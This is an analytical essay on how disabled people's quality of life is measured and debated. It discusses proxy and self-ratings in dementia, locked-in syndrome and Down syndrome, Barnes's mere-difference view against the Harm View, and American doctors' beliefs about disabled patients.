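The gap between patients' and carers' ratings tends to be wider when the patient's thinking is more impaired. *Effects of Exercise on Quality of Life in Subjects with Alzheimer's Disease* summarises studies of people with mild to moderate dementia in which depressed patients rated their own lives lower. Carers in these studies who were depressed or felt burdened by caring also gave lower ratings, so a carer's rating partly reflects the carer's own wellbeing.

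A worn-out carer who gives a low rating may be looking after someone who really is worse off. In *Quality of life and factors affecting it in patients with Alzheimer's disease*, carers gave lower ratings when the patient had behavioural problems that distressed the carer, and the effects of the problems and the distress are hard to separate. The factors measured in the study explained only 12% of the variation in the gap between carers' and patients' ratings in one analysis and 26% in another.

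If the strain of caring caused most of families' pessimism, paid staff should rate the same people's quality of life higher. Engel and colleagues cite studies in which they did. But *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia* (Robertson, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) pooled ratings of 1,290 residents and found almost no difference between families and staff (0.06 standard deviations). These families probably carry less of the daily burden than carers who do everything themselves, so the result is weaker evidence about those carers.

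Researchers also point to the patient's lack of awareness. Someone who doesn't realise that he can no longer cook or manage money may rate his life highly for that reason. But researchers commonly measure awareness by comparing the patient's and the carer's ratings of the patient's abilities, and *Dyadic influences on awareness of condition in people with dementia* observes that this assumes the carer is right. A pessimistic carer would make the patient look unaware and also widen the gap between their ratings of the patient's quality of life, so the carer's pessimism could explain part of the link between unawareness and that gap. Testing the patient's memory or cooking would give better evidence, because it doesn't rely on the carer's opinion.

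Patients also tend to compare themselves with their peers, while carers compare the patient with the person he used to be. A daughter may judge accurately how much her father has lost and still be wrong about how he feels day to day. Engel and colleagues report that patients and carers agree more about things a carer can see, such as mobility, than about emotional well-being. Carers may also fail to notice pain, so their errors aren't necessarily all pessimistic.

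### How far self-report can go

Engel and colleagues accept evidence that people with mild to moderate dementia can rate their own lives reliably. Beyond the moderate stage, memory, attention and insight fade gradually, and no single score marks the point where self-report stops working. Doctors often measure severity with the Mini-Mental State Examination, a test of memory and thinking scored out of 30, where 10 to 20 indicates moderate impairment and below 10 severe. Martyr and colleagues included only people who scored at least 15, could talk and could give informed consent. The average score across the studies Engel and colleagues pooled was about 19. Most of the evidence therefore concerns people in the milder half of the illness, and there is little evidence about people who no longer recognise their children.

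At diagnosis, people with Parkinson's disease dementia or dementia with Lewy bodies (a related disease) rated their lives about five points lower (roughly 0.8 standard deviations) than people with Alzheimer's disease did. At least for the earlier stages, this counts against the idea that patients' ratings stay flat because patients have stopped keeping track and answer "good" out of habit, since habitual answers would not have produced such a difference. It doesn't show that patients would notice a slow decline in their own lives, which is harder to judge.

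A patient who no longer remembers what he has lost may be spared some of the grief his family feels. He may still be worse off than he says if a life can get worse without the person minding, and questionnaires can't show whether it can.

### Locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but can't speak or move, though they can usually blink and look up and down. The most common cause is a stroke in the brainstem. Most healthy people would probably put the condition among the worst things that could happen to them.

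*A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) reported what was then the largest survey of well-being in people with locked-in syndrome. Of the 168 members of a French patients' association invited to answer a questionnaire with a helper, 91 replied and 65 answered enough questions to be included. They rated their lives from −5, for the worst period they had ever known, to +5, for the best period before the illness. Forty-seven (72%) scored 0 or above, with a typical score of +3, and 18 (28%) scored below 0, with a typical score of −4.

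Bruno and colleagues called the first group happy, a generous label for people who scored exactly 0, halfway between their best and worst times. Patients are less likely to rate themselves against other patients on this scale than on a rating out of 10, because its ends are the best and worst times they remember. But if a patient remembers her old life as better than it was, her present life will look worse on the scale.

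A bigger problem is that 103 of the 168 people invited gave no usable rating. The share of those invited who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if all 103 were unhappy, to 89%, if all were happy. For a majority to be happy, at least 38 of the 103 (37%) would have to be, which seems plausible but not certain. The 26 people who replied but left out key answers had more pain and less education than those included, and both tend to go with lower ratings. The unhappiest may not have returned the form, and people who join an association may be better connected than those who don't.

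Patients answered through helpers, often people they depended on. Bruno and colleagues had asked the helpers in writing not to influence the answers, but a patient who answers through his wife may still claim to be happier than he is. Many respondents were also less paralysed than the name "locked-in syndrome" suggests. They had lived with it for a median of eight years, 55% had recovered some speech, and 70% had recovered some movement in their limbs. Those who had recovered speech were more likely to be happy.

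Some of the other answers are hard to reconcile with happiness. Only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 58% did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Even among the happy, only about half wanted it. The rest may have thought their lives good but feared surviving with further damage, or felt they had had enough. Bruno and colleagues admit that this makes it harder to interpret what the happy respondents meant. Yet only four of the 59 people who answered the question about euthanasia (7%) wished for it.

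People who had lived with locked-in syndrome for longer were happier. This could be because people adapt, or because unhappy patients die sooner, which would leave a happier group of survivors even if nobody's mood had improved.

### Later surveys of locked-in patients

Following the same patients over time should help to distinguish adaptation from the effect of early deaths. In *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) followed patients through the same French association, so many of them may also have been in Bruno's survey. Of 197 people who received a questionnaire in 2007, 67 returned it, and 39 of those returned another in 2013. Of the 30 who gave ratings both times, 10 gave the same rating, 11 a higher one and nine a lower one.

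The median score rose from 1.5 to 3.0, but not all the same people answered in both years, and among those who did, the change was not statistically significant. Ratings therefore seem to have been stable rather than recovering, as expected, since most patients had already been locked in for years by 2007 and had probably done most of their adapting. Patients whose physical condition had worsened, such as by needing a feeding tube or developing chronic pain, gave ratings no different from the rest.

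Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, studied Polish patients locked in by ALS. They contacted 103 carers, heard from 25 and interviewed 19 patients at home. Twelve patients typed or selected at least some of their answers on an eye-tracking screen, and each interview took three to four hours.

| Survey | Invited | Rated their lives | Ratings from −5 to +5 |
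|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno and colleagues | 168 | 65 | 72% at 0 or above |
| Rousseau and colleagues, in 2007 | 197 | 46 | median 1.5 |
| Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues | 103 | 19 | 58% above 0, median 1 |

The Polish patients scored better when they rated the five areas of life that mattered most to them, with 17 of the 19 above the halfway point. Five (26%) had signs of clinical depression. The five with no remaining physical function all gave positive ratings and were not depressed, though five people are too few to support a general claim. Seventeen patients were on a ventilator through a tube in the neck and would choose it again, although most had received it in an emergency.

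Their carers, mostly spouses, guessed how the patients would answer and significantly overestimated how depressed they were. The carers also guessed a lower quality of life than the patients reported, but that difference could easily be chance. The paper's summary nevertheless states that carers significantly underestimated patients' well-being. With 19 patient-carer pairs, the study could have detected only a large error.

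Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, reviewed 13 studies and concluded that patients' psychological well-being was reasonable and that carers and professionals seemed to rate it too low. Depending on the study, 27% to 68% of patients had thought about suicide or euthanasia. For many of the patients who can communicate, then, life with the condition is better than people usually assume, though a substantial minority are very unhappy.

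### Adults with Down syndrome

Adults with Down syndrome have had the condition all their lives, so they have no earlier life without it to compare with the present one. In *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, Ijezie, Healy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 39 studies and reported that these adults rate their quality of life higher than proxies rate it.

The review covers 39 studies, but they provide limited evidence for that conclusion. Eleven collected only proxy reports and eight only self-reports. Among the rest, the review cites one that directly compared proxies' overall ratings with people's own. The studies used 51 different instruments, and all took place in high-income countries. Only seven clearly reported a good quality of life. Most of the other 32 measured only parts of life, such as friendships, exercise or work, so they didn't necessarily find a bad one.

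In their review, Ijezie and colleagues suggest that adults with Down syndrome may be content because their experience is limited and they have little to compare their lives with, whereas carers compare those lives with their own. They don't test this directly, and a carer's wider experience doesn't obviously make her a better judge of whether someone else enjoys his job. The adults and their carers also want different things, and in the reviewed studies they disagreed most about independence. Many of the adults wanted to live independently, marry and set their own rules, while mothers worried about sexual exploitation or about leaving them alone.

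Proxies can also miss things. In one study, adults with Down syndrome were more likely to name friends and colleagues in their social network, while relatives were more likely to name paid staff and organisations. The relatives didn't know about some of these friends or assumed they were unimportant, and a proxy who makes either mistake will probably underrate the person's life.

Self-reports from this group also have weaknesses, because speech difficulties and cognitive impairment can make the questions hard to answer. In four studies, a proxy helped. Both sides agree that poor integration into the community makes these lives worse, and several studies describe bullying, loneliness or depression.

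### When nobody can ask

Graham discusses patients diagnosed as vegetative, meaning awake but showing no sign of awareness. In brain-scanning studies, roughly 15% of these patients show that they are aware by following an instruction, such as to imagine playing tennis. One man who had seemed vegetative for 12 years answered researchers' questions by imagining one thing for yes and another for no. He told them that he was not in pain and that he enjoyed watching hockey on television.

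Philosophers and healthcare workers often assume that life isn't worth living for someone who can barely communicate. Graham argues that they have to prove it. Healthy people misjudge severe disabilities that they can describe fairly well, so they have even less reason to trust their intuitions about a condition that nobody can describe from experience. Letting someone die usually harms them, so Graham thinks the case for doing so needs evidence.

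The first point is persuasive, but it only removes a reason for thinking these lives are bad, without giving a reason to think they are good. The second point is weaker, because keeping someone alive through constant suffering would harm him too. We also can't generalize from one patient's report that he isn't in pain to the 85% who show no response in the scanner, most of whom may feel nothing.

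The results for locked-in patients may not extend to people who can't communicate, because the ability to communicate appears to matter a great deal to well-being. In Bruno's survey, patients who had recovered some speech were more often happy. In Rousseau's, those who relied on a yes-no code had a median rating of 2 in 2013, against 3 for the others. Someone who can't even answer yes or no may well be worse off than the patients in either survey, and more isolated.

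Graham and Naci (2021), in *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury*, warn doctors against treating recovered abilities as a measure of recovered well-being. More awareness might let a patient enjoy company, or only make him realise how bad his situation is. They distinguish between how good a person's experience is from moment to moment and how he would judge it afterwards. A patient who can no longer make that judgment may still have pleasant or painful hours. Carers can look for signs of these, although they may miss pain.

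A carer's rating is most useful when researchers can check it against the patient's own. If a woman with dementia and her husband both rated her life for four years before she stopped answering, researchers can see how far his ratings usually fell below hers and adjust his later ratings upwards. The adjustment may become wrong as her illness changes. If a patient has never been able to answer, nobody knows whether to adjust the carer's ratings up or down, or by how much.

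## The philosophical dispute over adaptation and disabled people's testimony

Even when a disabled person sincerely says her life is good and uses the rating scale as everyone else does, some philosophers doubt that it is as good as she says, because she may have adapted to her losses by wanting less. Others reply that this doubt wrongs her, and that hardly anyone would raise it about a person without a disability. More surveys can't settle the dispute, because both sides can accept that every answer is honest.

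### Three ways of adapting

People adapt to a disability in three main ways, according to the 2026 *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Disability and Well-Being*. They learn new skills, change their goals and the people they compare themselves with, and get used to things they found unpleasant at first.

The keen cyclist who loses the use of her legs may do all of these. She becomes a strong chess player. She stops wanting to win races and starts wanting to win the county chess league. After a year she hardly feels the ache in her shoulders from pushing her wheelchair. Whether each change makes her better off depends on the theory of well-being:

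| Change | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective-list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| She becomes good at chess | Better off if she enjoys it | Better off if it gets her something she wants | Better off, because it is an achievement |
| She wants to win at chess instead of cycling | Better off if she is less often disappointed | Better off, because she can get what she now wants | No better off, apart from any added pleasure or satisfaction |
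| She gets used to the ache | Better off | Better off if she wanted it to stop | No better off, apart from any added pleasure or satisfaction |

Her chess can count as a gain on all three theories, but they differ over the new goals and the fading ache. Desire theorists also disagree among themselves. Some count only the desires a person would have under ideal conditions, such as being well informed and thinking clearly. If the cyclist would still want to race under those conditions, then on their view her new goals haven't fully made up for the old ones.

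A life-satisfaction score can rise by the same amount whether a person learns to do more or comes to expect less. Oswald and Powdthavee estimated that severely disabled people regain about a third of their lost satisfaction in three years. A hedonist may be content with that figure, but an objective-list theorist needs to know which kind of adaptation produced it.

Disabled people often describe what they do as well as how they feel. The Stanford entry quotes Connie Panzarino, who at 42 was mostly paralysed, could swallow only puréed food and needed an assistant to reposition her every 20 minutes. She also ran a psychotherapy practice, owned her home, made art by mouth, had a lover, and took her blender out to dinner so that she could eat lobster with her friends. She presumably chose the good parts to describe, as most people would, but an objective-list theorist can find work, love and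 friendship in that life without relying on her feelings about it.

How well disabled people do on an objective list depends heavily on how its author words it. Martha Nussbaum once included using all five senses among the capabilities that a flourishing life requires, which implied that no deaf or blind person could flourish. From about 2000 she reworded the item as being able to use the senses, which a blind person can do by listening and touching. She made the change partly because so many disabled people were evidently flourishing. That is a sensible reason, but it means her list isn't a fully independent check on what disabled people report.

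Daniel Brock thinks that disabled people may do well in subjective terms, partly because they adapt, and still do worse in objective terms. Serious disabilities can shut people out of valuable activities and so give them less control over their lives. Stephen Campbell, Sven Nyholm and Jennifer Walter reply that prominent impairments are in principle compatible with achievement, happiness, knowledge and rewarding relationships. Both claims could easily be true. Brock's is about what tends to happen, and a paralysed person can achieve a great deal even if paralysis makes achievement less likely.

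### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they must be sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable in 1983 to introduce adaptive preferences, meaning preferences shaped by restricted options. Elster objects to how the fox's new preference formed, without reflection and because he couldn't have the grapes. Nussbaum objects to the preference itself, because the fox now prefers the worse option.

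Critics such as the health economist Christopher Murray suspect that disabled people who rate their lives as highly as anyone else's have persuaded themselves that what they cannot have is not worth wanting. Amartya Sen and others accept that a disabled person may be as satisfied as a non-disabled one, but find it absurd to conclude that she is equally well off, so they reject theories of well-being that imply it.

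Elizabeth Barnes, the best-known defender of the view that disability is a mere difference, answers Nussbaum's version of the objection. To show that a disabled woman has settled for the worse option, a critic must already know that life with her disability is worse, but her testimony was supposed to be evidence on that question. Without independent evidence, the critic relies on prejudice to decide which preferences count as adaptive.

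Barnes's reply also poses a problem for Sen's argument, which relies on the conviction that the satisfied disabled person can't be equally well off. Outsiders hold many convictions about disability that turn out to be wrong. Healthy people were sure that they would feel bad on balance after a year of dialysis, but actual patients felt good on balance. A defender of Sen could say that his conviction is about what people can do and be, not their moods. That defender would then need to show which valuable activities the disabled person has lost and what has replaced them.

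Elster's version doesn't assume that the lost option was good, so Barnes's reply doesn't refute it. A better reply is that people often adjust to restricted options. A man who moves north for work may come to love skiing and stop missing the beach. New parents lose most of their evenings, and many soon stop minding. People don't usually treat this contentment as sour grapes, and the Stanford entry argues that any test philosophers choose should apply equally to moving, marrying, having a child and becoming disabled. People who have lost the use of their legs have probably thought about that loss more than most parents have thought about losing their evenings.

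The sour-grapes fable also fits the evidence badly. Dialysis patients guessed that without kidney disease they would have been happier than healthy people really are. If they had talked themselves into thinking that health was overrated, they would not have expected so much from it. Patients who trade away years of life for better health also still value health. The fable may suit some people born with a disability, who never had the alternative. But someone who has never walked may not want to, and it takes an argument to show that she should want to.

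Even a person with a real adaptive preference need not be irrational. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's interests from those that are a poor guide to just policy. Suppose a wheelchair user no longer wants to visit the upper floor of her library, which has no lift. She may be right that her life goes well without access to it. The library still owes her a lift, even if she is content without one.

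### Disbelieving what disabled people report

The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when a hearer gives a speaker too little credence because of a prejudice about people like her. This wrongs the speaker as someone able to know things and tell others about them. Joseph Stramondo has applied the idea to disability, and according to the Stanford entry, treating disabled people's self-reports as especially or uniquely unreliable is a paradigm case. A near-textbook example is the institutional leader who heard Ubel's evidence that chronically ill people are about as happy as others and concluded that the patients were in denial.

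The charge holds only if disabled people's reports are doubted more than other people's. It doesn't apply to researchers who test everyone's ratings for recalibration, or who point out that healthy people misremember their own week. It does apply to a doctor who trusts a healthy man's "8 out of 10" but discounts a paralysed man's, unless the doctor has evidence that paralysed people use the scale differently.

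In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes (2016) argues from past experience that outsiders need very good reasons to call the disability-rights movement systematically wrong when it claims that disability isn't sub-optimal. People in the 1950s dismissed what gay people reported about their own lives, and people in the 1980s did the same to transgender people. These dismissals were mistaken and did serious harm. Barnes doesn't claim that activists are infallible.

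Her examples are groups whose testimony most of her readers now accept, which makes the record look more one-sided than it may be. Even so, mistakes of this kind do a lot of damage, and outsiders have a poor record on disability in particular, which seems enough to put the burden of proof on them.

Even if we believe disabled people, what their testimony supports is less clear. Some report that disability improved their lives, and others that it made their lives worse. Hiller, who has lived with chronic migraine for decades, finds it hard to see his disability as a mere difference. The surveys that find lower average well-being among disabled people are also based on their own ratings. Someone who believes activists but disregards survey respondents defers to only some disabled people.

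People also know more about how their lives are going than about how they would have gone. The dialysis patients described their moods carefully but seem to have badly overestimated how happy they would have been in good health. A disabled woman who says she enjoys her life should be believed for much the same reasons as anyone else. If she adds that she is no worse off than she would have been without her disability, she is guessing about a life she hasn't led. Her guess may be better than an outsider's, but nobody has much evidence about that life.

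### What each side claims

According to the Harm View, disability typically makes a person worse off. According to Barnes's mere-difference view, disability does not by itself make a person worse off. Barnes defended this view against a well-known objection in *Valuing Disability, Causing Disability* (2014). Reviewing her later book on physical disability for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Campbell and Stramondo explain that she groups being disabled with being gay or being male, as ways of having a particular kind of body that do not in themselves make life go worse.

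Barnes, who defends the mere-difference view, accepts that disability tends to make lives worse in present circumstances, given how many disabled people are poor, out of work and isolated. She also accepts that some disadvantages would remain in a fair society. Her own limited mobility, for example, would put her at a disadvantage in running and lifting in any society. But she denies that such disadvantages are systematically connected to a worse life overall. Critics often take the view to claim more than this. John Harris took it to mean that disabled people "are not harmed in any way", which Barnes calls a straw man.

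The Harm View also covers several claims. A strong version holds that disability is almost always bad for people, and a weak one holds that it is more likely than not to leave a person at least slightly worse off. Crawley (2022) argues in *What is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* that the view is best interpreted as the claim that a person is likely to be worse off with a disability than without one, all things considered. Much of Barnes's criticism targets the claim that disability is bad intrinsically or automatically, so one can accept that criticism and still hold Crawley's view.

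Disability may also affect people too differently for either slogan to be much use. The Stanford entry calls positions of this kind Complex Variation Views. Suppose disability were bad for 40% of the people who have it, good for 40% and neutral for 20%. It would then be false that disability is likely to be bad for a person, and equally false that it is likely to be good or to make no difference. The real proportions are surely less favourable. The entry argues that many philosophers who think they disagree, including Barnes, Crawley, Campbell and Stramondo, hold some version of this position. Barnes writes that the effect of a disability depends "on what it is combined with".

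According to the entry, philosophers agree on much else. Hardly any today expect a baby born with Down syndrome to have a life not worth living, or think that outsiders judge accurately how disability affects a life. On the other side, few if any claim that disability would typically have a neutral effect overall even in a world without ableism. Several critics of the Harm View are willing to concede its weak version and question only whether it matters much.

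Some of this agreement is easy to reach because the positions are so modest. The most widely accepted neutral view is that disability isn't intrinsically bad, and by that standard losing your house isn't intrinsically bad either, since all the harm lies in what follows from it. The weak Harm View is almost as easy to satisfy, because even a loss too small to notice would make it true. According to the entry, philosophers have argued mostly about how likely disability is to be harmful and little about how harmful it is. For a person deciding about treatment, the size of the loss is at least as important as its likelihood.

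A definition of disability can't settle the dispute. Kahane and Savulescu define disability as a condition that reduces well-being, much as a weed is defined as an unwanted plant, so a harmless disability is a contradiction. Under their definition, a contented blind man may not be disabled, and we still have to ask whether blindness is bad for people.

The remaining disagreement is over whether disability would still tend to make people somewhat worse off if society treated them fairly. Philosophers have tried to settle this with arguments as well as data.

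### Do fewer options make a life worse?

A common argument for the Harm View is that disability is likely to be bad for a person because it is likely to leave her with fewer options overall, and having fewer options is bad for her.

Options are hard to count because the total depends on how they are grouped. A café that sells water, two juices and three fizzy drinks offers six options, or three, or only two if the choice is between water and sugar. Disability can also add options, though Kahane and Savulescu doubt that it adds enough to compensate for those it removes. They argue that a hearing person can learn sign language, and could even choose to give up her hearing, but a deaf person can't listen to classical music. Barnes calls this "ridiculously simplistic" and points to a literature on Deaf Gain, the distinctive sensory and social experiences of Deaf people.

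Kahane and Savulescu are probably right about the number of options, on most ways of counting. But comparing options misses some of what Deaf people value, such as the experience of growing up in sign language, which a hearing adult doesn't get by taking evening classes.

Barnes relies more on denying that fewer options mean less well-being. Scrooge has far more opportunities than Bob Cratchit, but nobody thinks Scrooge has the better life. The swimmer Michael Phelps can do things with his body that the rest of us can't, but we don't think this makes him better off. In the University of Virginia's *What Philosophers Get Wrong About Disability* (2015), Barnes considers an intelligent, kind woman with a fulfilling career and good relationships who has no artistic talent. It isn't obvious that giving her artistic talent would make her better off.

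These cases show that having more options doesn't always make people better off, but not that losing options is harmless on average. Scrooge is badly off for reasons unconnected with his money, and Cratchit would welcome a raise. The woman without artistic talent has never missed it, whereas most people become disabled after building a life around abilities they then lose. Hiller makes a similar point about the argument that lacking one more ability can't matter because everyone already lacks infinitely many. People do mind what they miss, and their satisfaction depends partly on comparing themselves with others.

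Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman have a more substantial answer. They argue that the main goods of life, such as friendship, knowledge and pleasure, can each be had in many ways, and that most people have more ways than they need. A blind woman can find beauty in music and a deaf man in painting. Neither needs extraordinary powers in the remaining senses, because ordinary hearing or sight offers more beauty than anyone could exhaust.

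But having fewer ways to reach a good makes a person less secure in it. Suppose there are five ways to get some good, and each is open to a given person with a probability of one half, independently of the others. The chance that she misses out completely is one half multiplied by itself once for each way:

| Ways left | Chance of missing the good entirely | Added by losing the latest way |
|---|---|---|
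| 5 | 3% | – |
| 4 | 6% | 3 points |
| 3 | 13% | 6 points |
| 2 | 25% | 13 points |
| 1 | 50% | 25 points |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Asch and Wasserman's answer is a good reply to the strong Harm View and a poor one to the weak view. Losing one of five ways makes a person only very slightly worse off, but still worse off. Wasserman and Asch seem to accept roughly this, since they grant that disabled people may need more effort or luck to live equally well. Whether the extra effort makes their lives worse is debatable, because it might itself be an achievement.

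Jeff McMahan argues that a single disability may look neutral because other abilities compensate for it. If each disability were neutral, having all of them would be neutral too. But he thinks nobody can believe that a person with every disability would be as well off as most people, even in a society without discrimination. He concludes that individual disabilities must be bad and that their bad effects largely add up.

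In the example, losing the fourth way does about eight times as much harm as losing the first, so we can infer little about the effect of one disability from the terrible effect of the whole combination. McMahan could correctly reply that the first loss is still a loss of 3 points, but his argument supports only a small harm from a single disability.

### Why it is wrong to cause a disability

Blinding a stranger wrongs him, and a natural explanation is that it makes him worse off, which suggests that blindness is bad. Harris, McMahan, Peter Singer, and Kahane and Savulescu have all used some version of this argument. They reason that if disability were neutral, causing it would be as acceptable as curing it, which it plainly isn't.

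Barnes offers other explanations for why it is wrong to disable someone. Nobody has the right to interfere so drastically in another person's life without consent, and the victim may turn out to dislike being disabled. Adjusting to a new way of living is also difficult, even if the resulting life is just as good. The shorter encyclopaedia entry, *Disability and Well-Being*, compares this to changing a man into a woman by magic while he sleeps, which would be wrong even though it isn't worse to be a woman.

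This works well for adults. The panel studies confirm that the first year of a disability is the worst on average, so transition costs are real. But they can't explain the whole loss, because much of it remained years later in the same studies. Barnes could attribute the rest to ableism, and those studies can't rule that out.

Kahane and Savulescu look for cases in which Barnes's explanations don't apply. Suppose a woman is about to do something that she doesn't realize will leave her disabled, and a bystander who could prevent it does nothing. He hasn't interfered with her, yet he has surely done wrong. Barnes has a good answer, which is that becoming disabled can be a serious harm even if being disabled isn't, and bystanders should prevent serious harms when they easily can.

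The case of babies is harder, because parents constantly interfere in their children's lives and a newborn has no settled way of life to give up. Kahane and Savulescu ask us to imagine a pregnant woman who takes thalidomide for morning sickness, knowing that it will deform her child's limbs, or another drug that will make the child deaf and blind. Barnes replies that thalidomide is a bad example, because about 40% of the affected babies, some 4,000, died within a year. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the other drug, which needn't kill anyone, and Barnes agrees that taking that drug would be wrong.

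Barnes has difficulty explaining why inflicting disability is wrong. She can appeal to the stigma the child will face or to the mother's frivolous reasons. But neither explanation applies if, in a society that treats deaf people fairly, two loving Deaf parents painlessly remove their newborn's hearing so that the child can share their language and community fully. Many people would still think this wrong. The shorter encyclopaedia entry reports that Barnes accepts some counterintuitive results about young children and attributes the contrary intuitions to prejudice. *Why Inflicting Disability is Wrong*, a later handbook chapter, agrees with her that inflicting disability is wrong but finds that her explanations fail in a number of cases.

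Barnes thinks that people have the intuition about the newborn because they already believe that disability is bad, so it gives the Harm View no independent support. Kahane and Savulescu reply that philosophers routinely test theories against convictions. If a theory implies that torturing infants for fun isn't wrong, that is a good reason to reject it, and its defenders can't complain that the objection assumes what they deny. Barnes says that she never accused anyone of begging the question. Her complaint is that disability is a special case, because non-disabled people understand it so badly and their misunderstanding has done so much harm.

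Barnes has the stronger argument here, though not by as much as she suggests. The belief that deafening a baby harms it depends on a guess about what deaf lives are like, made mostly by people who have never been deaf and regularly contradicted by people who are. Nobody's belief that torture is wrong depends on a guess like that. The intuition about deafening a baby is therefore weak evidence of harm, but still some evidence. Even a slight harm would explain it. If removing a child's hearing made a good life only slightly less secure, parents would still need a strong reason to do it to someone who can't agree. So the argument is consistent with the weak Harm View, but it is almost no evidence of how bad deafness is.

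Cures also raise a difficulty for Barnes's position. If disability is neutral, curing a child's disability looks like the same kind of interference as causing one. She has said that it is wrong to try to turn an intersex child into a girl, but that making a girl intersex would be worse because of the prejudice the child would then face. Defenders of the mere-difference view can say the same about disability, or can reject her view of cures. Barnes does not object to research into cures, since some disabled people want them. She objects only to treating a cure as every disabled person's dream.

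Andrić and Wündisch (2015), in *Is it Bad to Be Disabled?*, also argue against the mere-difference view after examining Barnes's defence of it. Kahane and Savulescu add that their explanation is simpler, since it traces all these wrongs to the effect on well-being, while Barnes needs a different reason for each case. Barnes replies that we should expect the reasons to differ if disability is a mere difference, since blinding a colleague by accident and choosing an embryo have little in common except that somebody ends up disabled.

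### What averages can prove

Hiller thinks his survey findings show that the mere-difference view is probably false. If Barnes were right, the part of the average loss that ableism doesn't explain would be roughly zero, and Hiller thinks it isn't. Since he agrees that disability is neutral or good for many people, he proposes replacing the name "bad-difference view" with "negatively-averaged disability variantism".

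Hiller also checked the evidence that Barnes had relied on. She quoted two legal scholars who wrote that people who acquire disabilities typically suffer little or no permanent loss of enjoyment of life. The scholars cited three works for this. One was Carol Gill's argument against assisted suicide, and her fact sheet made a similar case. Another dealt only with spinal injuries. The third was a large survey in which, as Hiller points out, disabled people were more than four times as likely as others to be dissatisfied with their lives.

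Campbell and Stramondo raise a different problem, which they call counterfactual opacity. Nobody can know how a disabled woman's life would have gone without her disability. She might have flourished or been hit by a bus. Disability also combines with so many other things in a life that, they think, no generalisation about whether it tends to produce good or bad can be true.

Hiller answers with an analogy to smoking. Two people may smoke the same number of cigarettes and only one may get lung cancer, and we can't know what would have happened to either if they had never smoked. Researchers still established that smoking causes cancer by comparing large numbers of people and controlling for other causes. The panel studies do something similar with disability. If thousands of people become less satisfied with their lives when they become disabled and comparable people don't, not knowing how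 each life would otherwise have gone doesn't seriously hinder estimating the average effect.

The analogy helps less with variation. An average loss of half a point could mean that everyone loses half a point, or that a quarter of people lose two points and the rest lose nothing. The Stanford entry describes a hypothetical choice between two life-saving treatments. One moderately restricts how far every patient can move their limbs. The other has no effect or a slight benefit for 98% of patients, but leaves 2% totally paralysed and in severe chronic pain. The average harm might be about the same, but few patients would think the treatments equivalent. Campbell and Stramondo suggest that a few dreadful conditions, such as the infant form of Tay-Sachs disease, pull the average down. Hiller replies that most children with this disease are too young to appear in the surveys, and that Lucas found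 a small loss even among people with mild disabilities.

Smoking researchers also never had to estimate how much cancer cigarettes would cause in a society that nobody has seen, whereas testing Barnes's view properly would require knowing how disabled people would fare in a society without ableism. Philosophers disagree about what such a society would be like, and it could take many forms, some kinder to wheelchair users and others to autistic people. The Stanford entry suggests asking instead about a society that meets only the minimum demands of justice, which is easier to imagine but still hypothetical. Hiller's most direct evidence against the mere-difference view, the effect of pain and poor sleep, is strong for arthritis or migraine but has little bearing on deafness.

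Hiller and Barnes also mean different things when they ask what disability does "by itself". A committed runner who loses her legs will probably be worse off, but only because she wanted to run. Barnes can attribute the loss to the combination of disability and desire. Hiller counts it as an effect of the disability, because everyone who becomes disabled already has some desires, and they don't change easily. People born with a disability never had to change theirs, and he thinks their higher reported well-being shows some truth in the mere-difference view. Hiller's usage is more useful for predicting what will happen to a newly paralysed man, while Barnes's is more useful for deciding whether paralysis is a misfortune for someone who has always lived with it.

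A trait that comes with worse outcomes on average is not necessarily a misfortune in the ordinary sense. Men die younger than women on average, partly for biological reasons, but few people think it is a tragedy to be born male. Someone who holds the weak Harm View could accept that being male is slightly harmful too. The two sides would then agree about nearly everything except whether "harm" is a helpful word for this kind of disadvantage.

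Barnes examines the surveys carefully in her next book, *Health Problems*, and showed Hiller the proofs after a journal had conditionally accepted his paper. Hiller reports that she thinks her earlier book would have benefited from more attention to the surveys. They still interpret the studies differently, but he found that they agree on more issues than they disagree on.

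## How low estimates affect medical decisions and health budgets

Doctors and health officials have to make decisions about disabled people's treatment even though philosophers still disagree about how bad disability is. A doctor may advise against treatment because she expects the patient's life afterwards to be poor. A health service may refuse to pay for it because a sample of mostly healthy people gave that life a low score. Researchers have good evidence about what doctors believe, but much less about whether those beliefs change how doctors treat people. The effect of a low score on a budget can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

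### What American doctors believe

Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*, surveyed American doctors by mail in seven specialties, including family medicine, neurology and orthopaedic surgery. Of the 1,225 eligible doctors, 714 responded, a weighted response rate of 61%. On a five-point scale from "a lot better" to "a lot worse", 82.4% rated the overall quality of life of people with significant disability as, in general, "a little worse" or "a lot worse" than that of people without disability.

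The 82.4% combines doctors who answered "a little worse" with those who answered "a lot worse", so it is not the share of doctors who are wrong. The first group agrees with the panel studies and with most surveys in which disabled people rate their own lives. Doctors who answered "a lot worse" may well be too pessimistic. "Significant disability" also covers everything from deafness to severe mental illness, and the doctors presumably had different conditions in mind. Doctors who had a significant disability, or a relative with one, answered much like the rest (84.0% chose one of the two "worse" answers, against 81.7%).

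Iezzoni and colleagues did not design their survey to test whether these beliefs affect care. Their closest question was whether doctors welcomed disabled patients into their practices, and only 56.5% strongly agreed that they did. Doctors who didn't rate disabled people's quality of life as worse had 1.31 times the odds of strongly agreeing, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about one doctor in six was in this group, so the survey could have missed a modest effect. Doctors who were confident they could give disabled patients equally good care had 3.53 times the odds of strongly agreeing, a much stronger association.

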